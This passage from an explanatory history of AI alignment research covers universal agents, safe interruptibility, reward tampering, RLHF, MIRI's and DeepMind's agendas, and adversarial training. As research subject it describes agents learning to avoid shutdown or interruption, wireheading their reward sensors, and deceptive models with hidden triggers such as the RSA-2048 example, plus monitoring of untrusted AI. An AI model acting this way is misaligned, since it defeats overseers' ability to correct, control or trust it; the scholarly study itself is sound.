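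All these theorems are asymptotic, so an agent could behave terribly for a million years and still satisfy them. Leike and colleagues gave no rate of convergence and thought a finite-time guarantee was probably impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions. Bounds exist for much smaller classes of environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) bounds the number of steps on which an agent falls well short of the best value, but only when the environment is deterministic.

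Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with one safe arm that gives a reward slightly below 1 and 1,000 other arms, of which one gives 1 and the rest give 0. If the safe arm gives 0.99, an agent that always pulls it earns 10 points less over 1,000 rounds than one that always pulls the best arm. Thompson sampling loses about 500 points, because it tries half the arms on average before finding the best one. The same thorough exploration leads asymptotically optimal agents into traps, because any trap might hide a large reward. Cohen and Hutter later addressed this by letting the agent defer to a mentor.

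### Interrupting the agent

In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper offered a universal agent as a counterexample to some writers' fear that a superintelligent agent would resist being switched off because shutdown would reduce its expected reward.

They worried about what an agent learns from being interrupted. In one of their examples, the agent can take a route that gives a reward of 1 at every step but passes through a place where the operator may interrupt it. If interrupted, it loses that step's reward. It can also stay put, receive 0.9 per step, and never be interrupted. If each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, the route is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying put is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time,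 the route is worth no more than 1.75, so the agent learns to stay put, although the operator never meant to discourage the route.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it comes to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property in finite environments without traps. It estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it actually does. Sarsa, a related algorithm, learns from the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

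AIXI explores too little for the universal version of the theorem, so Orseau and Armstrong used Lattimore and Hutter's agent instead. This agent plans as if the true environment were the first one in a list that fits its experience, and it occasionally takes several random actions in a row. With small changes, it is safely interruptible, in the weak asymptotic sense, in every computable deterministic environment.

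The proof requires some uninterrupted exploration, so the button must sometimes fail. In the theorem, an interruption at step t can take effect with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, about one press in 14 does nothing at step one million, and one in 21 at step one billion. An operator trying to prevent a disaster could not accept that failure rate. The result shows that high capability alone does not force an agent to resist interruption, but it does not provide a reliable off switch. It also assumes the designers have already given the agent the right reward function.

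### Rewards the agent can tamper with

A capable agent may get high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the program is capable enough, it can alter its sensors to report a win whatever happens on the board. This is called wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, includes an example in which wireheading yields more reward than any policy that doesn't tamper with its sensors.

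Everitt and Hutter treated reward as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal itself. Their agent has a prior over utility functions, which assign a value to each state of the world, and it uses rewards to learn which function is the true one. This alone doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its reward sensor. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the true function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a false one, under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. It would then treat the report as proof that losing was good, so it expects a value of 1 from the plan.

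Their solution compares the reward the agent expects to observe in a state with the reward it would expect from an honest signal, given its uncertainty about the utility function. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions match in every state that might result. In the example, the doctored sensor is certain to report 1, but an honest signal would report 1 with probability only 1/3, so the constraint rules the plan out. Losing with an honest sensor is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

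Everitt and Hutter proved that under this constraint the agent's calculation no longer depends on the observed reward. It uses only the value of the state itself, averaged over the utility functions by their prior probabilities. The agent can still learn from rewards, but it can't plan to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. In a toy model with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always picked a state with a falsified sensor, while most of the states available to the constrained agent had unfalsified sensors.

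The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that the two predictions match whenever the sensor works correctly, but how to build such an agent was still an open question. The constraint also allows some tampering. In the chess example, it permits a sensor stuck at 0, which favours neither utility function. Everitt and Hutter therefore had to assume that an agent with no incentive to tamper with its sensor would not do so by accident.

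### Regret when rewards are corrupt

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) turned to many-step problems and measured performance by regret. They moved away from universal agents and studied environments with a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ because of a bug, a faulty sensor or deliberate tampering. Regret is calculated from the true reward alone.

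Without further assumptions, an agent can't reliably learn to earn high true reward. For every possible world, there is another that looks the same to the agent but in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to one per step, so the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that gets the maximum reward signal when it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits the sensor. If any signal might be corrupt, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

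They then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most a few states are corrupt, there are no traps, the agent can stay in any state it likes, and high rewards are common. A Bayesian agent that knows all this and tries to maximise the true reward can still fail almost completely. If 1,000 states might be corrupt and only two are, its average regret can reach 0.999 per step. The agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is false.

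Low regret becomes possible if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can check each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, then it learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time and its average regret goes to zero. With ten corrupt states, checking from 21 states is enough, because at least 11 of them are not corrupt and a majority vote gives the true reward.

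The proof bounds that time at about 4 × 10²² steps for an environment with 1,000 states and four actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other in ten steps on average. This is only an upper limit, and it was derived for an agent that explores at random. The condition is more useful to a designer than the bound. Everitt and colleagues concluded that careful human evaluations in the laboratory and learning values from stories could each satisfy it. They thought that inferring values from a supervisor's actions probably would not, because an agent sees those actions only from its present state.

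Where such feedback is unavailable, the agent can use a version of Taylor's quantilizer. It visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, its average regret per step is at most about 0.06, even if an adversary picked the corrupt ones. At 1%, the bound rises to 0.19. The bound relies on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones. A more general version of the theorem covers environments where the agent must keep moving to earn rewards, but its bound may be much weaker.

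### An agent outside its world

Critics object that AIXI tells us little about real systems because nobody can run it. *From AGI to ASI* calls this the "big crux". Computing power is not the only obstacle. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it never considers a world that contains AIXI. The formula also places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by actions and observations, whereas a real system runs on hardware that its own actions can damage. Researchers call this the problem of embeddedness. Even highly general formalisms like AIXI do not apply to reasoning about one's own reasoning, according to a 2016 document on MIRI's research published by Open Philanthropy.

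Replacing AIXI with a computable agent does not restore the universal guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic agent can meet even the weak standard in all computable environments. For any such agent, there is an environment that runs a copy of it to predict its next action and gives a reward of 1 for every action except that one, so the agent never receives any reward.

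One reply treats AIXI as an ideal to approximate. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. They replace the sum over all programs with context tree weighting, an efficient way to average over many simple predictors, and the search over all policies with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures. Leike and Hutter had shown that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, because later rewards count for little and a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps is therefore enough. The theorem requires only that such a table exist, and no general procedure can fill it in. AIXI's guarantees also don't automatically apply to practical approximations.

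The objection is weaker against the negative results. Leike and Hutter's argument about dogmatic priors applies to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, and the theorems on corrupted rewards concern finite environments. More computing power would not remove either obstacle. The work on corrupted rewards also places the agent's reward sensor inside the world, although the agent's memory and reasoning remain outside.

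Other researchers have tried to extend the theory to the rest of the agent. In their 2025 paper on grains of truth, Cole Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that includes all computable ones and the best replies of Bayesian agents that reason about the class. Such agents can therefore include one another among their hypotheses, which AIXI cannot do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, so their uncertainty about the world includes uncertainty about themselves. Wyeth and Hutter also revised how AIXI assigns value. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, and theorists often interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines interpreting it instead as ignorance about what comes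 next.

These papers answer the objection that a universal agent cannot represent other agents like itself. They do less to address physical damage to the agent. AIXI can already represent its own destruction as an environment that returns blank observations and no reward from some point on. But it cannot learn from experience which actions lead there, because the first such action destroys it.

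## 2017 to 2026: why most researchers turned to empirical methods

Between 2016 and 2018, several researchers who had worked on guarantees moved to experiments. Christiano went to OpenAI, Leike left Hutter's group for Google DeepMind, and MIRI let its machine-learning agenda lapse. They gave different reasons, and none thought theory was useless.

### Learning from human preferences

Christiano was at OpenAI by February 2017, when MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* noted that he and MIRI were pursuing different research directions. Later that year he, Leike, Amodei and three co-authors published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper of OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody can easily write down a reward function. Leike described the method in a podcast interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*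 (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). It has three parts:

1. A person watches two video clips of the agent and says which is better, or that they are about the same.
2. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that agree with the person's choices.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward.

The predictor models each choice as a noisy comparison of total rewards. If the rewards it assigns to the two clips add up to r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). For totals of 3 and 1, that is 88%. If the person prefers the second clip, training adjusts the rewards to make that choice more probable. The team used this method to teach a simple simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

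This method resembles Christiano's earlier designs, in which a human scored a share of the learner's answers, but it has no regret bound. The experiments also showed why the feedback has to continue. When the researchers stopped giving it, the agent went on learning and reached situations absent from the predictor's training data. The predictor kept assigning rewards without any indication of uncertainty, and in some cases the agent learned strange, unintended behaviour.

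Researchers went on to apply the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the method was very simple compared with most theoretical ideas, and that he had mostly helped it happen sooner than it otherwise would have. He thought most theoretical computer science has little chance of affecting practice, and that this is usually clear in advance, because the easy theoretical problems are seldom the ones that matter to practitioners.

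In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had generally expected to return to that work, so his years at the company were not a rejection of theory.

### Low regret without a proof

In 2018 Christiano discussed his research agenda online with Yudkowsky and other readers. The agenda developed from ALBA and kept its cycle, in which a human and copies of one model oversee the training of the next. Yudkowsky expected networks trained on labelled data to make odd errors on inputs that look ordinary. Christiano answered that a network may do badly when its data change, but developers can retrain it on the new data. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, achieving an online regret bound in practice.

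If so, ordinary training already provides the property that Christiano's 2016 designs had assumed. He considered it harder to deal with a model that, when the data change, fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. People could then not retrain the model, however small its average error had been. Christiano hoped to find models that satisfy an easier condition on every input, namely that they never take an action from which people cannot recover. Such a model could be very cautious about irreversible actions and still do its job.

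One reader took the word "guarantee" literally and tried to work out which theorem the plan relied on. The number of bandit arms seemed exponentially large. Christiano pointed to Exp4, an algorithm for bandits with advisers, whose bound separates the number of hypotheses from the difficulty of exploring. Exploration gets easier if the learner sees a demonstration of a good answer in each round. To the reader's surprise, Christiano did not plan to prove any of this. Researchers would be able to see whether training was working, and he thought this part of the system did not need a provable bound because nothing in it would be trying to defeat them.

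By 2018, Christiano was using regret bounds mainly to describe how he expected learners to perform, and he was content to test those expectations by experiment. He reserved worst-case reasoning for catastrophic failures. A reader worried that a learner that had always done well might later face a harder task. Christiano agreed that after training stops, a system may perform arbitrarily badly until it gets corrective data, and that this data generally comes too late if the failure is catastrophic.

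Christiano hoped to get worst-case safety out of good average performance by repeatedly asking the overseer to find an input on which the current model would behave catastrophically. If the overseer fails at 10% of these searches, those searches are wasted, but the model need not misbehave 10% of the time. Three independent searches would all fail only once in a thousand tries. A reader objected that an overseer could do well on average and still fail every time on the one model that mattered. Christiano proposed giving searches on the current model about half the weight in the overseer's training, so that consistent failure would greatly lower its average performance. Developers could also freeze a model that seemed safe and test it for much longer. All this assumes that the overseer can find the bad inputs, and Christiano said the approach would fail if it could not.

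### Decisions that depend on one another

Another participant doubted that good average performance and an absence of catastrophes would add up to a good system. In symbols, the plan scores a policy π by

E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)).

Here o is an observation, a is the action that the policy π takes in response, f rates that action, and c measures how catastrophic the policy's behaviour is. The first term averages over ordinary observations, and the second uses the worst observation. The formula rates each decision separately, but in many tasks the decisions interact.

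The participant mentioned programming, where one wrong character can crash a program. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000-character programs and gets 99.9% of the characters right. If the errors fall at random, only 37% of the programs have no errors. If the errors all fall in the same few programs, up to 99.9% have none. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, and no single wrong character is a catastrophe.

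The participant also doubted that one can separate avoiding catastrophes from the rest of a large task, such as helping to prevent nuclear war. People could break the task into small decisions and have several models vote on each. If 11 models each err independently 10% of the time, the majority errs about three times in 10,000. But copies of the same model are likely to err together, so the majority may err almost 10% of the time.

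Christiano conceded that he had spoken carelessly and that the risk of catastrophe is part of everything a system does. He thought the overseer could deal with many of the interactions when scoring decisions. For example, it could penalise a wrong character even in a program that already contained other wrong ones, because the fully trained system should get them all right. The catastrophe term had the narrower purpose of avoiding extreme weights in training. Without it, a decision that matters a million times as much as the others would need a million times the weight, which causes the same trouble as the huge penalties in the bandit posts.

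He added that every decision-maker has these difficulties, so the objection matters only if an unaligned system would handle them better. One possible competitor is a system that has learned to plan for the long term in pursuit of some arbitrary goal. Christiano thought his proposal could compete with such a system only if informed oversight, which was still an unsolved problem, worked well enough to use everything the system knows.

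### The end of MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In 2016 MIRI announced that half of its team would work on the new agenda. Progress was slow from the start. MIRI rated its 2016 work on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). It gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification, the two areas that included most of the agenda. It had predicted a 3 for both, and it predicted a 1 for both in 2017. MIRI said that the researchers left the agenda on good terms and that their departure was the main reason it spent less than planned in 2017.

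Taylor, who led the agenda, wrote in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, that her main reason was that the problems were very difficult. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition about how to solve them. Looking back, she thought the work on inductive ambiguity (the tank problem) was probably a dead end, though she was not very confident of this.

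Taylor also found that the problems did not suit pure theory, because it was unclear what would count as a solution. Some had no recognisable mathematical statement. She found it hard to imagine the premises or conclusion of a proof that would give high confidence in a system. This difficulty is more basic than a loose bound or a slow algorithm, because it arises before there is a theorem to prove. Taylor still strongly preferred theory and did not turn to experiments. She concluded that the problems needed new philosophical ideas first.

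MIRI's senior staff had also come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, sooner than before. First-hand accounts suggest that this change does not explain why the agenda ended. Taylor recalled that some researchers were already revising their forecasts when she conceived the agenda. MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, it would probably resemble present-day machine learning, which was a reason to study machine learning more.

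MIRI's next work was more experimental, but it had little in common with the work at OpenAI or DeepMind. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes software that its researchers were building to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. They were looking for an alternative to gradient descent that was designed from the beginning to be transparent, and they kept the details private. They did not want to make existing systems more robust, because they thought an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align. In a later summary, MIRI dated this engineering-heavy phase to 2017–2020 and said that policy and communications had since become its top focus.

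### Leike and reward modeling

Leike finished his doctoral thesis under Hutter in 2016. He then went to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to concentrate on theory, but left for DeepMind after about six months. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said he had come to think that empirical research was more valuable in AI safety because few people were doing it, there was a lot to do, and progress seemed easier. He still thought people should work on safety problems with theoretical methods, though this seemed harder to him.

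Leike and his DeepMind colleagues, including Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, who also came from Hutter's circle, turned the method of the 2017 paper into a research agenda. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) assumes that models can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. For tasks too complex for people to judge alone, the paper proposes that they get help from agents trained in the same way on simpler tasks.

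The agenda's goal is a "minimal viable product" that is good enough in practice. It describes complete trust in a system as impossible and unnecessary, and requires only enough evidence to say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones. The goal in MIRI's agenda had been zero significant mistakes after some period. The relative standard is much easier to meet, but it puts no limit on total harm. If a new system fails half as often per decision but people use it for 100 times as many decisions, there will be 50 times as many failures.

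Leike and his co-authors list five ways to build trust: design choices, testing, interpretability (understanding a network's inner workings), formal verification, and theoretical guarantees. As an example of testing, they compare learned rewards with the true scores in nine Atari games. The two agree well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. This comparison requires a true score, which most of the tasks they had in mind lack.

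Formal verification, in which a computer proves that a trained network has some property, had by then reached networks with over a million parameters. But if the property is itself something a network has learned from users, the proof is only as good as what that network learned. Leike and colleagues wrote that there was a "dire lack" of theoretical guarantees for popular deep networks and training methods.

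Theory still influenced the agenda's design. Earlier work on corrupted rewards had shown that an agent needs information about states it has not visited, and the agenda calls for reward models that are accurate in those states. The agenda also suggests blocking dangerous actions outright, since an agent may accept a large penalty in return for a larger reward later.

Leike moved to OpenAI, where in 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever led a team with a four-year plan to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and have it solve the rest of the alignment problem. Leike explains the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Under this plan, the difficult theory could wait until AI systems were able to help with it, but people would first have to judge whether such a system was trustworthy. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

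### Four technical objections

The main general arguments against provable guarantees are that realizability fails, the algorithms are intractable, the bounds do not cover deep networks, and powerful AI will arrive before the theory is ready.

Theorists concede that realizability fails for real learners. In the 2018 discussion, Christiano accepted that a regret bound is not enough without also showing that some member of the comparison class does well. He hoped to argue that if machine learning can do something powerful, it can also learn the subtasks needed to do the same thing safely, as long as those are not much harder. Kosoy's programme instead uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Experiments have the same problem, because a set of tests also leaves out most of the world. The backflip team found the predictor's errors only because they could see the agent behaving oddly.

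The objection about computing power is correct for the most general algorithms, and their inventors have never denied it. AIXI is uncomputable, and a Bayesian mixture becomes too large to run long before its bound becomes too weak to be useful. For example, a mixture could give equal weight to every possible setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters. Its total log loss would exceed that of the best setting by at most 16 billion × ln 2, or about 11 billion nats. Over ten trillion predictions, this averages about 0.001 nats each, which is a strong guarantee. But the mixture would have to run 2 to the power of 16 billion networks at every step. Gradient descent needs far less computation because it adjusts a single network, but nobody has proved that it comes close to the same bound.

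That gap is the third objection, and it was the strongest in 2018. If Christiano was right that gradient descent has low regret in practice, part of the gap may not matter. But his evidence came from data people had happened to try, whereas a worst-case bound covers data chosen by an adversary. Leike pointed out in his interview that changes too small to see can make a network misclassify an image. The same changes often work on a second, separately trained network, so an attacker doesn't need access to the target. Christiano also acknowledged that nobody knew the exact regret bound of a trained network. Without that bound, nobody can calculate how many more errors the network will make.

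Guarantees for idealised agents have a related gap. A sympathetic commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* objected that AIXI comes with whatever goal its designer writes down. The theory therefore leaves out inner alignment, the problem of whether training gives a system the goal its designers intended. The commenter also regretted that only a tiny minority did work related to AIXI, even among mathematically minded alignment researchers.

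The argument that time is short has no bearing on whether guarantees are possible. In 2017 MIRI cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a sign that known methods could go further than expected without new conceptual breakthroughs. Its staff still thought it fairly likely that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. A researcher can accept that time is short and still work on theory if the alternative seems unlikely to succeed. MIRI reasoned this way in 2018, when it was looking for new foundations even though many of its staff were alarmed by the speed of progress. Google DeepMind later drew the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast.

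### Google DeepMind's approach in 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. In 2019, Rohin Shah had questioned the assumptions of *Learning with catastrophes* but supported work on stronger guarantees. He and his co-authors, who include Everitt, Krakovna and Legg, acknowledge that some approaches might offer more robust and general theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. The alternatives are more ad hoc and have "rough edges", but developers can use them sooner.

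Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" considers it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and that AI systems doing research could then speed up progress further. It therefore favors "anytime" measures, which developers can quickly add to their existing training process.

The approach relies on approximate continuity instead of a worst-case guarantee. It assumes that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers gradually increase computing power and research effort, although progress may be very fast in calendar time. Developers can then test their methods on each generation of systems and correct them before the next. The methods need to work only for the capabilities likely to appear over the next few steps, not for an arbitrarily capable system. The paper leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work.

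The assumption is reasonable for capabilities, which researchers can measure. It is less reassuring for a deceptive model, whose behaviour may change abruptly once it has an opportunity to do harm, even if its abilities have grown smoothly. For this case, Shah and colleagues plan a second line of defence, which treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

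The paper also outlines safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. A theorem could serve as evidence in such a case, but the main evidence the paper describes comes from tests. Against misuse, for example, it relies on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and on red teams that try to get past the safeguards. Red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but the paper says that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

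## 2018 to 2026: adversarial training in place of exhaustive search

In 2016 Christiano proposed using red teams as a practical substitute for the exhaustive search in his hardening procedure, and Google DeepMind's plan uses them in the same role. He returned to the idea on 1 February 2018 in a post about making learned systems reliable in the worst case. He thought the difficulty of doing this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning might be impossible.

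### Malign and benign failures

Christiano first narrowed the goal by distinguishing what he called benign failures from malign ones. A system fails benignly when it performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle an unfamiliar situation, and malignly when it stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. For example, a medical assistant's muddled answer about a rare disease is a benign failure, while subtly false advice meant to make the clinic depend on the assistant is a malign one.

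Benign failures, like human incompetence, can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. He concentrated on malign failures, which seemed less likely and perhaps avoidable.

Some designs blur the distinction. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search may find a strategy that exploits the error, so an innocent mistake can have a malign result. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour would sharpen the distinction, but called this highly speculative.

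He also assumed an overseer considerably smarter than the model in training. He hoped to get one from amplification, in which a human works with many copies of a trained model. Such an overseer might recognise a malign failure when it saw one. The remaining problem was to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

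Adversarial training was one of three approaches Christiano listed. Its weakness is that some failures will always be harder to find than the ones already found. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so a year of searching would find the first 24 failures and a thousand times as much effort would find only ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce failures that the adversary missed.

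He therefore looked for ways to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary could use tools for inspecting the network or get help from copies of the model. It could also count as successful if it triggered reasoning that might lead to catastrophe in another situation, or it could directly control part of the model's internal computation. That control must be limited, because an adversary with full control can make any model fail.

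Verification requires proofs that are extremely hard to obtain for complex models, and someone has to specify what counts as behaving badly. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification. Developers would need the slow model only during training, and verification would make a faster model as reliable as the slow one. The first trusted model would still have to be made reliable, but it might have to answer only a small range of questions.

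Christiano called interpretability "transparency". He compared the problem to that of aliens who breed humans to do mathematics and can test only their behaviour. The humans might solve every problem faithfully because they believe they will otherwise die, but stop as soon as they see a chance to escape. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they would know this in advance.

Christiano thought this approach was particularly suited to malign failures. A malign failure requires intelligence, and gradient descent makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part affects performance in training. The part that would later cause the failure must therefore already be active on training data, where researchers could look for it. But if developers keep correcting whatever they find, they may be left with the failures they can't understand. He advised anyone unsure of their methods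 to treat even one discovered catastrophe as a near miss and rework the whole project.

An earlier version of the list included implicit ensembles, such as Bayesian neural networks, which represent many possible models at once. Such a system could abstain when its models give different predictions, much as a KWIK learner does. Christiano dropped them because he had become too pessimistic about the approach, though he thought useful techniques might remain.

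Rohin Shah accepted that each approach might remove some failures, but doubted that any could provide a guarantee. An adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but developers would also need a strong argument that it had done so, and Shah thought this standard very hard to meet "knowably". He saw transparency as extra safety rather than a guarantee, because nobody could show that the tools revealed every possible failure in a form people understand.

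Shah also expected verification to need many more queries than training, each to a specification that takes a lot of time and resources to evaluate. Christiano answered that this depends on the property being verified. If almost any model can be adjusted slightly to satisfy the property, while the task itself takes nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might add little to the total work. Shah agreed that the extra work was not clearly an obstacle, but his objection about knowing when the search is complete still stood.

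### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano published an updated version of the post, *Worst-case guarantees*, in January 2019. Later that year, Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) developed Christiano's answer to a related difficulty, which is that an adversary may be unable to construct the input on which a model fails. Hubinger did this work at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance.

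The proposal replaces "catastrophic" with a condition called acceptability. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. The condition has to be strict enough that people can be happy with any model that always meets it and performs well on average, but loose enough that meeting it doesn't make a hard task much harder.

Hubinger's main example is a deceptive model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and nobody knew its factors in 2019. An ordinary adversary cannot trigger the bad behaviour, because it would have to factor the number first. But someone might publish the factors while the model is in use, and the model could check them by multiplying. The same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce, including a future date.

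In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. The adversary can't be allowed to use descriptions that assume the failure they are supposed to reveal, such as "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", because then no model could pass.

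Hubinger preferred to weight the descriptions by how likely they are. For a description α, the model's penalty depends on

P(an input in deployment fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α).

If one input in 10,000 fits the description and the model would fail on 90% of those, the product is 0.00009. A description that assumes the failure no longer needs a special ban, because inputs that fit it are very unlikely to occur for a good model, which makes the first factor tiny.

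The overseer must now estimate both probabilities. It has no input that contains the factors, so it cannot estimate the second by sampling and must infer from the model's internals what the model would do. Hubinger thought this might be feasible, because an overseer built by amplifying the model should have whatever information the model has about its own triggers. But such an overseer may share the model's faults, so Hubinger suggested using an earlier version of the model that developers still trust, and checking often enough that no new version can become deceptive between checks.

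A model may also fail at random, with no trigger. Suppose it behaves acceptably in m training steps, every step in training and deployment is an independent draw from the same distribution, and all failure rates seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of at least one failure in n deployment steps is then n/(m + n + 1). After a million good steps, the chance is about 0.1% for the next thousand steps, but 50% for the next million. Even this modest assurance requires deployment to look exactly like training, and a deceptive model would search for any difference between them.

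Relaxation therefore removes the need to construct a bad input, but the overseer has to understand the model well enough to predict what it would do in situations nobody can create. Hubinger gave conditions under which the method would succeed but did not prove that any training procedure meets them. One condition is that a bad model cannot convince the overseer that it is acceptable.

### When no single decision matters much

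None of these methods is necessary if developers can correct every error before it does serious harm. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls this situation low-stakes and defines it as one where people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In particular, AI systems must be unable to seize control or corrupt their own training before the next correction.

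The definition uses two quantities, ρ and k. ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected total value, assuming that an aligned model makes every later decision. k is the delay, measured in decisions, before new data can affect the system. The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve over T decisions.

Suppose one decision can lose at most one unit, and retraining takes 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, the allowed loss over a million decisions is 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million, it falls to 0.01 per decision. If one decision could lose a million units, the allowed loss over the first million decisions would be 100,000 units per decision, making the bound useless.

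Christiano argued that online training can meet this goal if it has a good objective. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total value if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned model takes over afterwards. Write yₜ for the system's actual output and y*ₜ for the aligned model's. Then

Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ),

because both sides describe the same future, in which the system has made its first t decisions and the aligned model makes the rest. If we add up the losses Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all steps, the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is the value of aligned decisions throughout minus the value the system actually achieved. The total loss is therefore the sum of the losses at each step, which is the quantity a regret bound controls.

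Stochastic gradient descent has a regret bound of the required form when the losses are convex and the comparison model is fixed. Retraining limits the total loss when the inputs change, so developers don't have to anticipate difficult cases.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the argument is heuristic for them. Christiano pointed out that if gradient descent can't find the best network, the aligned model used for comparison has the same limitation. Any satisfactory alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thought the regret argument needs basically the same explanation. As in 2018, he thought the experimental evidence was consistent with this view.

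The argument also assumes that training uses the true values Uₜ, which nobody can compute when a decision's consequences take years to appear. Christiano settled for a system that does as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. The main difficulty is then finding a good enough objective. This difficulty remains even when stakes are low, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

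A later reader of the post thought existing techniques were good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, though without anything close to a formal proof. The high-stakes half of the problem would remain, and Christiano did not yet know how to formulate it.

### Redwood Research's experiment

Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, worked on the high-stakes half through a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the task, in which a harmless failure stands in for a catastrophe. A system reads three sentences of a story and must add a fourth that does not introduce a physical injury to any character. As in Christiano's 2016 model, humans can judge any example during training but cannot check every output in use.

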